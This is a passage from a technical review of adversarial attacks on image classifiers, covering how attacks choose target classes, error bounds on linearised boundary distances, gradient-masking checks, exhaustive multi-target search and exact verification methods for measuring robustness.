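At each step, an attack that raises this loss follows the gradient of a single gap, the one to the wrong class with the highest logit. The forward pass identifies that class, and one backward pass gives the gradient. The attack can therefore update its target at every step without extra passes, however many classes the model has.

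However, margin loss chooses its target again at each step using only confidence, not how fast each gap closes. In the example with classes A and B, the gap to A is smaller at the start, so margin loss moves towards A and stops at (0.5, 0). At that point the gap is 0.5 to A and 1.2 to B, so the attack never turns to B. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.7, it would wrongly record the image as robust. A random start would fix this if the second input began above 0.35, because B would then have the smaller gap whatever the value of the first input.

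The same thing can happen even when the logits are linear. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) describe a model with a one-dimensional input and three classes. One wrong class is within the perturbation budget, and the other is in the opposite direction, beyond the budget. From half of the possible starting points, an attack that maximizes margin loss moves towards the class it cannot reach.

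As in MiBTack's search on graphs, the class that leads at the start tends to stay in the lead. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*. Under Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent with momentum and automatic step sizes, the class targeted by the margin loss changed at least once for only 1.36% of images. For nearly all the others, the attack was effectively a targeted attack on the class that led at the start.

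Their own attack, ACG, combines each new gradient with the previous search direction and moves farther per step. It changed target class on 42.47% of images, an average of 2.14 times per image. With five restarts for each attack, ACG had a higher success rate than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 models, usually by about a percentage point or less.

ACG's extra successes may come from changing the class it pursues. The two attacks ended up pursuing different classes on 96% of the images where only ACG succeeded, which make up 0.68% of the total, compared with 6% of the images where both succeeded. These figures don't prove that changing class was the cause, because ACG's longer steps could help in other ways too. But on the images where only ACG succeeded, an attack that stayed with its first class would probably have kept failing however many steps it took.

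The early steps matter most. Yamamura and colleagues ran hybrids of Auto-PGD and ACG on the model where the two attacks' success rates differed most, at 49.67% for Auto-PGD and 55.77% for ACG. Hybrids that started with ACG's search directions and later switched to ordinary gradients succeeded about 55.8% of the time, regardless of when they switched. Hybrids that started with ordinary gradients and switched to ACG's directions reached 50.85% at best, and only about 49.7% if they switched later, when the search had already settled and it was too late to diversify.

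Changing class more often does not always help. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReACG, a version of ACG that takes even longer steps and pursues more classes per image. With margin loss, ReACG lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.34 percentage points more than ACG on ten ImageNet models. On 20 models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under ReACG ranged from 0.27 points lower than under ACG to 0.32 points higher. In runs of 400 steps or more on these two datasets, ACG usually did better. On ImageNet, ReACG did better at every length tested, perhaps because a thousand classes leave more alternatives to explore.

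### Fixing the target when only scores are visible

An attacker who sees the model's output probabilities but not its gradients cannot compute closing rates directly. Estimating them would take many queries, so the model's confidence in each wrong class is the natural guide. Some attacks of this kind do not compare the wrong classes at all. SimBA tries small changes from a fixed set of patterns one at a time and keeps those that lower the probability of the correct class, regardless of which wrong classes gain. One accepted change may raise the probability of dog, and the next may raise that of fox.

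*Opportunistic Target Selection*, by Florent Tariolle and Florian Yger (May 2026), adds a target to such attacks. The attack runs as usual for a few steps, then picks the wrong class with the highest probability and raises that class's probability until the prediction changes or the budget runs out. It never changes target again. Tariolle and Yger tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and up to 10,000 steps. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the success rates were:

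| Target | SimBA | Square Attack with cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 81% |
| Leading class after a few steps | 70% | 94% |
| Class reached by the untargeted attack | 70% | 95% |
| Random wrong class | 14% | 53% |

Square Attack changes random square patches of the image. The gain was smaller on other models, such as from 46% to 52% for SimBA on a vision transformer, and there was almost no gain where the untargeted attack already did well.

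Random targets did far worse than no target at all, so committing to a fixed target does not by itself explain the gain. But the choice of target need not be exact. The method often chose a different class from the one the untargeted attack reached, and still did about as well as an attack aimed at that class. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on an ordinary network, several classes are probably within reach, and a fixed-budget attack needs to reach only one of them.

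The few untargeted steps contribute little. In a separate test with higher success rates, SimBA succeeded 79% of the time when it targeted the clean image's runner-up class and 80% with the full method. The results were close because SimBA's small early changes did not change the order of the classes, and the full method chose the clean-image runner-up in every run. Square Attack disturbs the order more, and five untargeted steps raised its success rate from 96% to 99%, a difference of three images. Varying the length of the untargeted phase between 5 and 500 steps made no significant difference.

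With margin loss, Square Attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with or without a fixed target, given up to 15,000 steps. With cross-entropy loss, fixing the target raised its success rate from 85% to 98%. Tariolle and Yger conclude that their method is a substitute for margin loss, but argue that it is still needed because margin loss requires logits and their method requires only a ranking of the classes. However, log-probabilities give the same gaps as logits, so an attacker who sees the full list of probabilities can compute margin loss exactly, and SimBA could use it to accept or reject changes. They compared losses only on Square Attack, so it is unknown whether SimBA with margin loss would still gain from a fixed target.

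Fixing a target also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained models, tested on 50 images each. On the robust ResNet-50, the attack succeeded within 100 steps on most of the images it could fool, and it failed on 21 or 22 images with or without a fixed target. Only nine or ten images took more than 100 steps to fool, and these were the ones where a better direction could have saved many steps. Fifty images are too few to detect the differences of a percentage point or less that separate the best white-box attacks on robust models.

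### When another ranking is worth its cost

SimBA did better when it stopped drifting between classes, while gradient attacks with margin loss did better when they changed class more often. These results are compatible because the attacks started from opposite extremes: SimBA had no target, and Auto-PGD almost never left its first one. The models also differed. On an undefended network, many classes may be within reach and switching between them wastes steps, whereas on a robust network perhaps only one is, and an attack that settles on another class will fail.

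The number of passes also limits how often an attack can rank the classes by distance. For a gradient attack of 100 steps, the totals are approximately:

| How the attack chooses its target | Passes with 10 classes | Passes with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised distance, once | 210 | 1,200 |
| Linearised distance, at every step | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Margin loss | 200 | 200 |

With ten classes, ranking at every step takes about as much computation as five fixed-target attacks. With 1,000 classes, it takes as much as 500 such attacks, and using the same computation to attack several fixed targets is almost certainly better. MALT does this by ranking the classes once and then attacking the nine nearest. Ranking at every step is practical for DeepFool because it takes so few steps.

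Changing the target class partway through does more harm in a minimum-norm attack than in a fixed-budget one. DeepFool's final perturbation includes every step it took towards an abandoned class, unless a later step undoes it. In a fixed-budget attack, such steps only waste time, because the size of the final change doesn't matter as long as each pixel stays within the limit. FAB falls between the two because it uses its later steps to remove the unnecessary change.

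Changing target also wastes steps when two classes are almost equally near and the attack could reach either. Small differences in the estimates can then make it alternate between them, and progress towards one may undo progress towards the other. Recording the target class at each step makes a failed run easier to diagnose. If the run alternated between two classes, a sensible next test is a separate run on each. If it kept the same target throughout, a run aimed at a different class is likely to reveal more than extra steps towards the first.

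## When the estimate points to the wrong boundary

The linearised distance is calculated as if the gap to a class kept closing at the same rate as at the unmodified input. In a deep network that rate changes as the input moves, so the estimate can be too short or too long. If the boundaries of two classes are at similar distances, these errors can make the farther one appear nearer.

### How large the error can be

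Suppose that, within some radius of the image, the gradient of the gap to class $k$ never differs from its initial value by more than a fraction $\alpha$ of its initial length:

$$\|\nabla g_k(x+\delta)-\nabla g_k(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \alpha\,\|\nabla g_k(x)\|_2.$$

For a linear gap, $\alpha$ is zero. Write $v$ for the initial length of the gradient, which is the closing rate. The gradient is never longer than $(1+\alpha)v$, so a change of ℓ2 size $s$ can lower the gap by at most $(1+\alpha)vs$. Closing the gap therefore takes a change of at least $g_k/((1+\alpha)v)$. A move straight against the initial gradient lowers the gap by at least $(1-\alpha)v$ per unit, because the altered part of the gradient can undo at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the progress. The gap therefore reaches zero at $g_k/((1-\alpha)v)$ or earlier. Since $g_k/v$ is the linearised distance,

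$$\frac{\tilde d_k}{1+\alpha} \;\le\; d_k \;\le\; \frac{\tilde d_k}{1-\alpha}.$$

This holds only if $\alpha$ is below 1 and applies up to the upper limit. The same argument works for ℓ∞ if gradient lengths are measured in the ℓ1 norm.

Now take two classes, A and B, with the smaller estimate for A. A is certain to be nearer only if its largest possible distance is below B's smallest:

$$\frac{\tilde d_A}{\tilde d_B} \;<\; \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

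| α | True distance if the estimate is 1 | Order is certain if the ratio of estimates is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 to 1.11 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 to 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 to 2.00 | 0.33 |

Under the same limits, with $\alpha = 0.2$, the class with the smallest estimate is at most 1.5 times as far away as the nearest class. These limits describe the worst case. If all the gaps closed more slowly than estimated by a similar factor, every estimate would be wrong, but the classes would still be in the right order.

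The fraction $\alpha$ has to describe the gradient of the gap, which can change by a much larger fraction than the gradients of the two logits. In an earlier example, the cat logit had gradient (5, 0) and the dog logit (4, 0), so the gap had gradient (1, 0). If the cat gradient shrinks by only 10%, to (4.5, 0), and the dog gradient stays the same, the gap's gradient shrinks by half. Estimates are therefore probably least accurate for classes that resemble the predicted class, and the runner-up is often one of them.

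### A reversal through curvature

Take an image with two inputs, both at zero, and two wrong classes with the gaps

$$g_A = 1 - 2x_1, \qquad g_B = 0.9 - 2x_2 + x_2^2.$$

The gap to A is linear, so its linearised distance of 0.5 is exact. The linearised distance to B is 0.9/2 = 0.45, which makes B look nearer. But the gap to B closes at a decreasing rate and reaches zero only at $x_2 = 1-\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.68$. A minimum-norm attack aimed at B would return a distance 37% larger than the true minimum of 0.5. A fixed-budget attack aimed at B with a limit of 0.6 would wrongly record the image as robust.

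The ratio of the two estimates is 0.9, so a change of about 5% in the gradients is enough to make the order uncertain. By the time the input reaches the boundary with B, the gradient of that gap has changed by 68%. Ranking the classes again after each step, as DeepFool does, would not help, because after the first step B appears to be 0.18 away while A is still 0.5 away, so DeepFool continues towards B.

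Curvature can also make the estimated distance too long. If the last term of $g_B$ were $-x_2^2$, the gap would close faster and faster and reach zero at 0.38.

One extra forward pass per class can reveal the problem. If the gap were linear, it would be zero at the estimated boundary point. In the example it is still 0.2025 there, which is a fraction $q = 0.225$ of the original gap. Fitting a parabola to the gap along this line moves the estimated crossing to

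$$\tilde d_k\,\frac{1-\sqrt{1-4q}}{2q},$$

which is the correct 0.68 here, because the gap really is a parabola. If $q$ is above 1/4, the parabola never reaches zero, and there may be no boundary in that direction. Melamed and colleagues mention ranking by a second-order approximation as a question for future research.

### How linear networks are at this scale

A ReLU network is exactly linear in a tiny region around each input and strongly nonlinear over long distances. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how close the network is to linear at a scale in between, the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues call this scale mesoscopic and prove that certain two-layer networks are almost linear at it.

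The network in the theorem has a single output, $N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$, with $m$ hidden units. Training starts from random weights and adjusts only the first layer, while each output weight $u_i$ stays fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. The slope of the activation function $\sigma$ is at least $\beta > 0$ everywhere and changes by at most $L$ per unit of its input. A smoothed leaky ReLU meets these conditions, but an ordinary ReLU does not, because its slope jumps at zero and is zero for all negative inputs. All the training data lie in a flat subspace with $\ell$ dimensions, fewer than the $d$ dimensions of the input.

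The proof concerns directions at right angles to that subspace. The training data have no component in those directions, so training never alters the weights there and they keep their random starting values. When an input moves off the subspace, the slopes of the hidden units change, but these changes combine with random weights and mostly cancel. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a move of length up to $R$ changes the off-subspace part of the gradient by at most

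$$20LR\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{d-\ell}}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right),$$

while the length of that part is at least about $\beta$ when $d$ is large. The ratio of the two, which plays the role of $\alpha$, shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. This requires $R$ to grow more slowly than $\sqrt{d-\ell}$, and both $d-\ell$ and $m$ to grow at least in proportion to $d$. Earlier work had proved that adversarial changes exist in these off-subspace directions.

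The bound is too loose to certify anything about real images. With 3,072 input values (the size of a CIFAR image), 3,000 hidden units, about 3,000 off-subspace dimensions, $\delta = 0.01$ and $L = \beta = 1$, the formula allows $\alpha$ to be as high as 2.4 when every input value changes by 8/255. When $\alpha$ is 1 or more, there is no upper limit on the distance. Realistic activations may make this worse. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the best robust accuracy when the activation's largest second derivative, the theorem's $L$, is between 4 and 10.

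A fixed ℓ∞ budget also violates the condition on $R$, because changing each of $d$ pixels by $\varepsilon$ gives a change of ℓ2 size $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, which grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. The network in the theorem has a single output, so the theorem does not directly address the order of several classes.

Melamed and colleagues also measured $\alpha$ on two adversarially trained networks, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. For each test image, they applied a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 8/255 (CIFAR-100) or 4/255 (ImageNet) in 100 equal steps and computed how far the gradient had moved from its initial value. In random directions, $\alpha$ stayed very small and varied little between images. In the direction of the gradient, each step changed the gradient only slightly, but the changes added up, so $\alpha$ was larger and varied more. They plot the values without stating them, so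 0.2 is only illustrative.

The results for the gradient direction matter more because attacks move in that direction, but they may understate what happens in an ℓ∞ attack. According to the appendix, the gradient was scaled to an ℓ∞ norm of $\varepsilon$. Taken literally, this moves only the pixel with the largest gradient by the full $\varepsilon$, whereas a sign step moves every pixel that far.

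The average $\alpha$ was nearly the same on both datasets, although an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values. Melamed and colleagues take this as support for near-linearity in high dimensions. However, the ImageNet budget was half as large, and $\alpha$ might have been higher on ImageNet if the budgets had been equal.

In a second experiment, they followed the logits from an image to its adversarial example and compared them with straight lines predicted from the initial gradients. The two looked similar for the images they show, but the logits looked less linear for one of the two earlier photographs on which AutoAttack had failed. They conjecture that networks are less linear in the adversarial directions of images that are hard to attack. If so, the estimate is least accurate on the images where a better target is most likely to change the result, though MALT found a working target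 for that photograph.

Adversarial training seems to make boundaries flatter. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the boundaries near 50 CIFAR-10 test images bend in each direction. Boundaries were flatter after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture or the accuracy on unmodified images. The boundaries of ordinarily trained networks tended to curve away from nearby images. Boundaries also bent more in the directions where they were close than in random directions, which is a problem for the estimate because attacks use the close directions.

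Flat boundaries are only indirect evidence that the estimate is accurate, because its accuracy also depends on how steadily the gap between the two classes' outputs shrinks from the input to the boundary. In the earlier two-class softmax example, the boundary was perfectly flat, but the estimated distances computed from probabilities were far too large.

Paiton and colleagues also found more varied classes near the images after adversarial training. For each image, they searched for 50 directions at right angles to one another in which a boundary was close, and recorded the class on the other side. The entropy of these classes, which is higher when they are more varied, rose for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, and its average rose from 1.52 to 1.70. Robust models may therefore have more accurate estimates but also more classes whose boundaries could be the nearest.

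Some training methods encourage linearity directly. *SORA* (2026) describes one, ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024 to stop models from learning to resist only one-step attacks. ELLE picks two random points in the box of allowed changes around an image and a third point on the line between them. It penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value on a straight line between the losses at the first two. This takes three forward passes and no input gradient, so checking a finished model with the same calculation, using a gap instead of the loss, would take little compute. The check could still miss problems, because it tests random directions, in which Melamed and colleagues found networks to be much more linear.

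### Error bounds for a search along the gradient

A more careful estimate keeps the direction of the initial gradient but finds the distance by running the model. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) move the image in a straight line against the gradient of the gap and search for the distance $t$ at which the gap first reaches zero. For class B in the curvature example, $t$ is the true distance, 0.68, while the linearised distance was 0.45. The search took about 15 to 17 passes per class.

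Because the search ends on a real boundary, $t$ is never smaller than the boundary distance $d$. Brau and colleagues prove that it is not much larger either if the image is close enough to the boundary:

$$\frac{t}{\rho} \;<\; d \;\le\; t,$$

where $\rho$ is a number between $\sqrt2$ and 2, and the first inequality holds for images within a distance $\sigma(\rho)$ of the boundary. If A and B are both within this range, A is certain to be nearer when $t_A$ is less than $t_B/\rho$.

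$t$ can exceed $d$ because the gradient at the image may not point along the shortest route, or because the boundary may bend away from the line. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle between the gradient's direction and the shortest route. Suppose that, within a distance $d$ of the nearest boundary point, the boundary stays within $\beta d$ of a plane, where $\beta$ now measures the bending. Then the line must cross the boundary within a distance of $(1+\beta)d/\cos\theta$.

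Brau and colleagues set $\beta = \cos 2\theta$, the most bending their argument allows, so $\rho = 2\cos\theta$ and never falls below $\sqrt2$. Allowing less bending gives a tighter bound over a shorter range. For example, with $\theta = 10^\circ$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $t$ is at most 1.12 times the true distance.

The choice $\rho \approx 1.461$ gives the longest range that they can guarantee:

$$\sigma \;\ge\; 0.135\;\frac{\min\|\nabla g\|}{\max\|\nabla^2 g\|},$$

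where $\nabla^2 g$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and the minimum and maximum are over a region around the boundary. The range is unlimited for a linear gap and shrinks as the curvature increases. The proof assumes that the gap has derivatives of every order, which is not true of ReLU networks, and nobody can easily compute the minimum and maximum for a large network.

Brau and colleagues therefore estimated the range from test images, as the smallest distance at which $t$ exceeded $\rho d$. For $d$ they used the smallest change that any of three attacks had found. They tested four small networks, leaving out images far from the boundary:

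| Images | Average $d$ | Average $t$, best of all classes | Average $t$, runner-up's direction only | Range for ρ ≈ 1.461 | Share of tested images within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.17 | 1.47 | 1.65 | 0.59 | 11% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 16% |
| Traffic signs | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.22 | 0.58 | 14% |

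Within these ranges, the lower limit $t/\rho$ exceeded the smallest known distance for only 8 of 3,282 images. But the ranges covered at most a sixth of the tested images, the ones closest to a boundary. Farther out, estimates from one gradient were less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the average $t$ was 1.7 times the average $d$, while the average for DeepFool, which recomputes its gradients, was 1.2 times.

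The table also shows that searching only in the runner-up's direction gave distances 5% longer on CIFAR-10 and 33% longer on traffic signs than the best of the searches for all classes. The distances were longer even though the single search stops wherever any class, not just the runner-up, overtakes the predicted one.

### Gradients that vanish or mislead

In some networks, the gradient at the image gives almost no information about how the network behaves nearby. If a layer blocks the gradient, the closing rate is zero and the estimated distance becomes enormous, however near the boundary is. A single class affected this way drops to the bottom of the ranking. If every class is affected, the pseudocode given earlier divides every gap by the same tiny constant and so ranks the classes by confidence, without warning.

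Small, rapid fluctuations can make the estimate far too short. Suppose a gap is

$$g(t) = 1 - 2t - 0.01\sin(1000t)$$

after a move of length $t$. The ripple never changes the gap by more than 0.01, and the boundary is still about 0.5 away. But the gap's initial slope is −12 instead of −2, so the linearised distance is only 0.083.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, give automatic tests for problems of this kind. Three of them are useful for checking a ranking:

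| Problem | How it shows | Likely effect on the estimate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Far too long | Replace the derivative of the blocking layer with the identity |
| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | Often too short, and may change from run to run | Average over random changes |
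| Dead end | An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails | Points to a boundary that is not there | Change the loss |

The test for dead ends works because an attack with no size limit could turn the image into any other image, including one from another class. The test for noise would miss the ripple in the example, which changes the gap by only 1%. Comparing the gradient at the image with gradients at a few random points nearby would reveal the ripple.

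Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe a problem that the usual checks for blocked or noisy gradients do not detect. The gradient of a gap combines the gradients of two logits, and one of them may be large enough to determine the direction alone. In their one-dimensional example, the input starts at 0 and can move by up to 2 either way. The correct class's logit falls steeply to the right, while the wrong class's logit rises gently to the left. The combined gradient points right, where the prediction never changes, but an attack would succeed on the left. The linearised distance therefore describes a boundary that does not exist and misses the real one. (In a linear model this imbalance would be harmless. It misleads only when the steep slope does not last.)

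Ma and colleagues found imbalanced gradients in 6 of 17 defences. An attack that only raises the highest wrong logit is normally weaker than one that works on the gap between that logit and the correct one. It was stronger on four defences with strongly imbalanced gradients, so comparing the two attacks is a simple test for the problem. Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing, which trains a model on softened labels such as 90% cat instead of 100%, as a major cause. Their own attack works on one logit alone for the first steps and then switches to the gap.

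Misleading gradients can also arise by chance during training. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 ten times with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, changing only the random seed. In seven runs, the network resisted projected gradient descent much better than it resisted Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They compare the robust accuracy of a normal run with that of an unstable one:

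| Attack | Normal run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The unstable network is about half as robust under AutoAttack, but someone who ran only projected gradient descent would have preferred it. FAB, which uses linearised boundaries to choose its steps, did worse than Square Attack on this network. On at least 7% of the test images, Square Attack found an adversarial example within the budget and FAB did not. The problem was more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so models with many classes may be particularly at risk.

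Li and colleagues also tracked how similar the signs of the gradient were at different steps of the same attack. In a linear model the signs would never change, but in the unstable run the similarity fell sharply as the network's robustness became illusory. Recording this similarity during an ordinary attack requires no extra passes, and when it is low, a ranking based on the first gradient may be wrong.

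## Attacking every class and using the result as a check

The most direct way to check a ranking of the classes is exhaustive search, which runs a full targeted attack toward every wrong class and keeps the smallest successful change. With many classes, this takes too much computation for routine use, but running it on a small sample of images shows how well a one-step estimate works on a particular model.

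### MultiTargeted

In 2019, Gowal and colleagues described MultiTargeted, a fixed-budget version of this search. Ordinary projected gradient descent raises the same loss on every restart and changes only the random starting point. MultiTargeted also changes which wrong class it targets, using each restart to reduce the gap to that class. It splits the restarts evenly among the classes, so the total number of steps stays the same, and counts any misclassification as a success.

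If the logits are linear and the set of allowed changes is convex, one restart per wrong class provably finds the best possible attack. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, as the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits do. With linear logits, the gap between the predicted class's logit and each wrong class's logit is also linear, so following its gradient downward leads to its lowest value within the limit from any starting point. If some class can overtake the predicted one, the restart aimed at that class will succeed. Margin loss has no such guarantee, because it may target a class that can't overtake the predicted one within the limit.

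In a test on a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes, ordinary projected gradient descent with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that an attack could change enough to cause an error. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, and 92.39% of the time when only one was. MultiTargeted succeeded on all of these inputs. With more classes, the ordinary attack did worse when fewer wrong classes were within reach, and a robust model leaves few within reach.

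In a linear model, the linearised distance is also exact once it accounts for the pixel limits, so a full attack on each class adds nothing. This limits the theorem's usefulness, because exhaustive search is worth the computation only on models that the theorem doesn't cover.

On trained networks, the results were mixed. Both attacks used the same number of gradient steps in each row:

| Model | Robust accuracy, ordinary attack | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
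|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Handwritten digits, standard adversarial training | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The CIFAR-10 differences are small, but they remained after the ordinary attack had run 180 restarts of 1,000 steps each. On about half a percent of the images, it kept missing an adversarial example that an attack aimed at the right class could find. The 44.05% has also held up well, since Pintor and colleagues listed 44.0% two years later as the best evaluation of what appears to be the same model.

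On ImageNet, a network with extra layers for removing noise from its features looked more robust than the standard version under the ordinary attack, but the two performed equally well under MultiTargeted, which attacks several classes.

### Why a search of every class can still miss the nearest boundary

In a nonlinear network, the gap to a class can have a local minimum above zero, where a targeted attack can get stuck. Suppose the gap to class A starts at 1, falls to 0.2 at a change of 0.4, rises to 0.4 at a change of 0.5, then falls again and reaches zero at a change of 0.7. An attack that starts at the original image follows the gradient to a change of 0.4 and stops there, because the gap rises in both directions. If class B has a flat boundary at 0.9 and the other classes are farther away, exhaustive search names B as the nearest class, at 0.9, even though the boundary with A is closer,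 at 0.7.

A restart finds the boundary with A only if it begins beyond 0.5. MultiTargeted gives each class only a fraction of the restarts, so on a network with many such low points it can do worse than an attack that uses all its restarts on one loss. Gowal and colleagues think this happened with the digits. They looked at how the logits' gradients varied at a hundred random points around each image, and found the larger digit networks much less linear than the CIFAR-10 networks. On another large digit network of their own, MultiTargeted left robust accuracy at 92.96%, compared with 91.98% for the ordinary attack. Giving MultiTargeted nine times as many restarts lowered this to 92.05%. On a smaller and more linear digit network, MultiTargeted did better than the ordinary attack without extra restarts.

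Gradient attacks in ℓ2 work particularly badly on the digit network in the table. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) reports tests of the network on 500 images with ℓ2 changes of up to 2.0. Projected gradient descent with 10,000 restarts left robust accuracy at 53.6%, and Carlini and Wagner's attack left it at 64.4%. The paper's own attack, which does not follow the gradient of a loss, lowered it to 3.2%.

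The gradient attacks in that test were untargeted, so some of their failures may have come from pursuing the wrong class. But increasing Carlini and Wagner's attack from 10,000 to 100,000 iterations lowered robust accuracy by only 0.8 points, which suggests that the attack was stuck. Much of the error would probably have remained even if the same kind of attack had been run once per class.

### Exact distances on small networks

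To establish the true distance to the nearest boundary, a method has to rule out every smaller change to the input, which attacks cannot do. This is possible in principle for ReLU networks, because each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. The input space therefore divides into flat-sided regions. Within each region the same units output zero, so the network is linear and the nearest point of every boundary is easy to compute.

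*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduces GeoCert, which searches these regions outwards from the image. GeoCert keeps a list of the sides of all the regions it has visited, sorted by distance from the image, and repeatedly takes the nearest one. If that side lies on a decision boundary, its distance is the exact minimum, because everything closer has already been searched. Otherwise, GeoCert enters the region behind it and adds that region's sides to the list. If time runs out, the distance reached so far is a proven lower bound on the minimum.

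Mixed-integer programming instead represents each ReLU by a yes-or-no variable and gives the whole problem to a general-purpose solver, which uses bounds to discard large groups of combinations at once. On networks with 40 and 70 hidden units, the solver and GeoCert found the same distances, the solver in less than 6 seconds per image and GeoCert in less than 22. Neither finished within five minutes on a network with 60 hidden units and the same number of layers as the 70-unit network, so the number of units alone does not determine the difficulty. The networks were trained differently, which may explain why the 60-unit network was harder.

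These networks only had to tell ones from sevens, so each image had only one wrong class to target. Jordan and colleagues report that the exact ℓ2 distances were on average 31.6% shorter than those from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Since the attack could not have targeted the wrong class, all of that excess must have come from its failure to find the closest adversarial example.

Marro and Lombardi used a mixed-integer solver on ten-class networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. Including test runs and attacks, the work took about 45,000 processor-core hours for 18 networks and some 2,300 images each, or roughly an hour per distance. They excluded the 12% of digit images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the solver failed to prove the minimum distance. The 2% to 5% overshoot they found for the best of seven attacks therefore applies only to images the solver could handle, and attacks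 may do worse on the others.

The public UG100 dataset contains the networks, the exact solutions and the attacks' results. Anyone can compute linearised distances on these networks and check them against the exact nearest class without running a solver. The result would apply to small networks, which may be more or less linear than the model someone wants to test.

Verifying larger networks requires asking an easier question. The verifiers that compete each year in VNN-COMP, like the earlier verifiers for graphs, only check whether some change within a fixed limit fools the model. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner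 and colleagues, 2025) lists the same sizes. Both also list a network with 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 tasks allow changes to only a single pixel.

The tools do not solve every task on the list. The 2026 report gives timeouts for six CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks from a benchmark built on certified training, which makes networks easier to verify. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, ran out of time on 1.3% to 14.3% of the images, depending on the network.

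| Method | What it returns | Size of network |
|---|---|---|
| GeoCert | Exact minimum | 70 hidden units, two classes |
| Mixed-integer solver | Exact minimum for most images | Up to about 80,000 parameters |
| Verifier | Yes or no at a fixed limit | A few million parameters |
| Croce and colleagues' region search | Upper bound | 2.8 million units |

The last method in the table solves one small problem per wrong class inside each region it visits. Visiting every region would give the exact minimum, but there are far too many, so the search samples 400 or 500 regions near the best altered image found so far. It can therefore miss the minimum, as other attacks can, though it is a strong attack. It took 150 hours for 500 images on a CIFAR-10 network, or 18 minutes per image.

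A verifier can still confirm the nearest class with a single query per image. Suppose the smallest change that exhaustive search finds in ℓ∞ has size $s$ and makes the model answer fox. The verifier then checks whether any change up to $0.99s$ fools the model. If it proves that none does, $s$ is within about 1% of the true minimum, and no other class is nearer than fox by more than that. If it finds a change that works, exhaustive search missed a smaller change, and the verifier's example gives a smaller upper bound. The 1% margin is useful because rounding can change a model's answer very close to a boundary. If the verifier runs out of time, it establishes neither result.

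### How to audit a one-step estimate

Most people who measure robustness work with models too large for exact methods, so they have to use exhaustive search as the reference. The audit starts with a random sample of images that the model classifies correctly. Choosing images on which some other attack failed would give a misleading result, since the estimate may do unusually well or badly on them. For each image, the procedure is:

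```
rank the wrong classes by linearised distance
e = first class in the ranking

for every wrong class k:
    run a minimum-norm attack aimed at k, to the end
    reach[k] = smallest change in this run that fooled the model
    for every wrong class j that the model predicted during the run:
        best[j] = smallest change so far, from any run, that produced j

n = class with the smallest best[n]        # nearest class found

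hit    = (e is n)
place  = position of n in the ranking
excess = reach[e] / best[n] - 1
```

The procedure keeps two records because an attack aimed at dog may first produce an image classified as fox. That image belongs in `reach[dog]` because it counts as a success for the attack aimed at dog, and also in `best[fox]` because it is evidence about the distance to fox.

The code should give every class the same number of steps and restarts, and it must not stop at the first success. Pintor and colleagues' minimum-norm attack suits this because it has a targeted version and can start from either the original image or an image of the target class. If it starts from the target class, it first runs ten steps of binary search along the line between the two images to get close to the boundary. Using both starting points reduces the risk of getting stuck. In the example with classes A and B, an attack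 that approaches from A's side finds the boundary at 0.7 without passing through the low point at 0.4.

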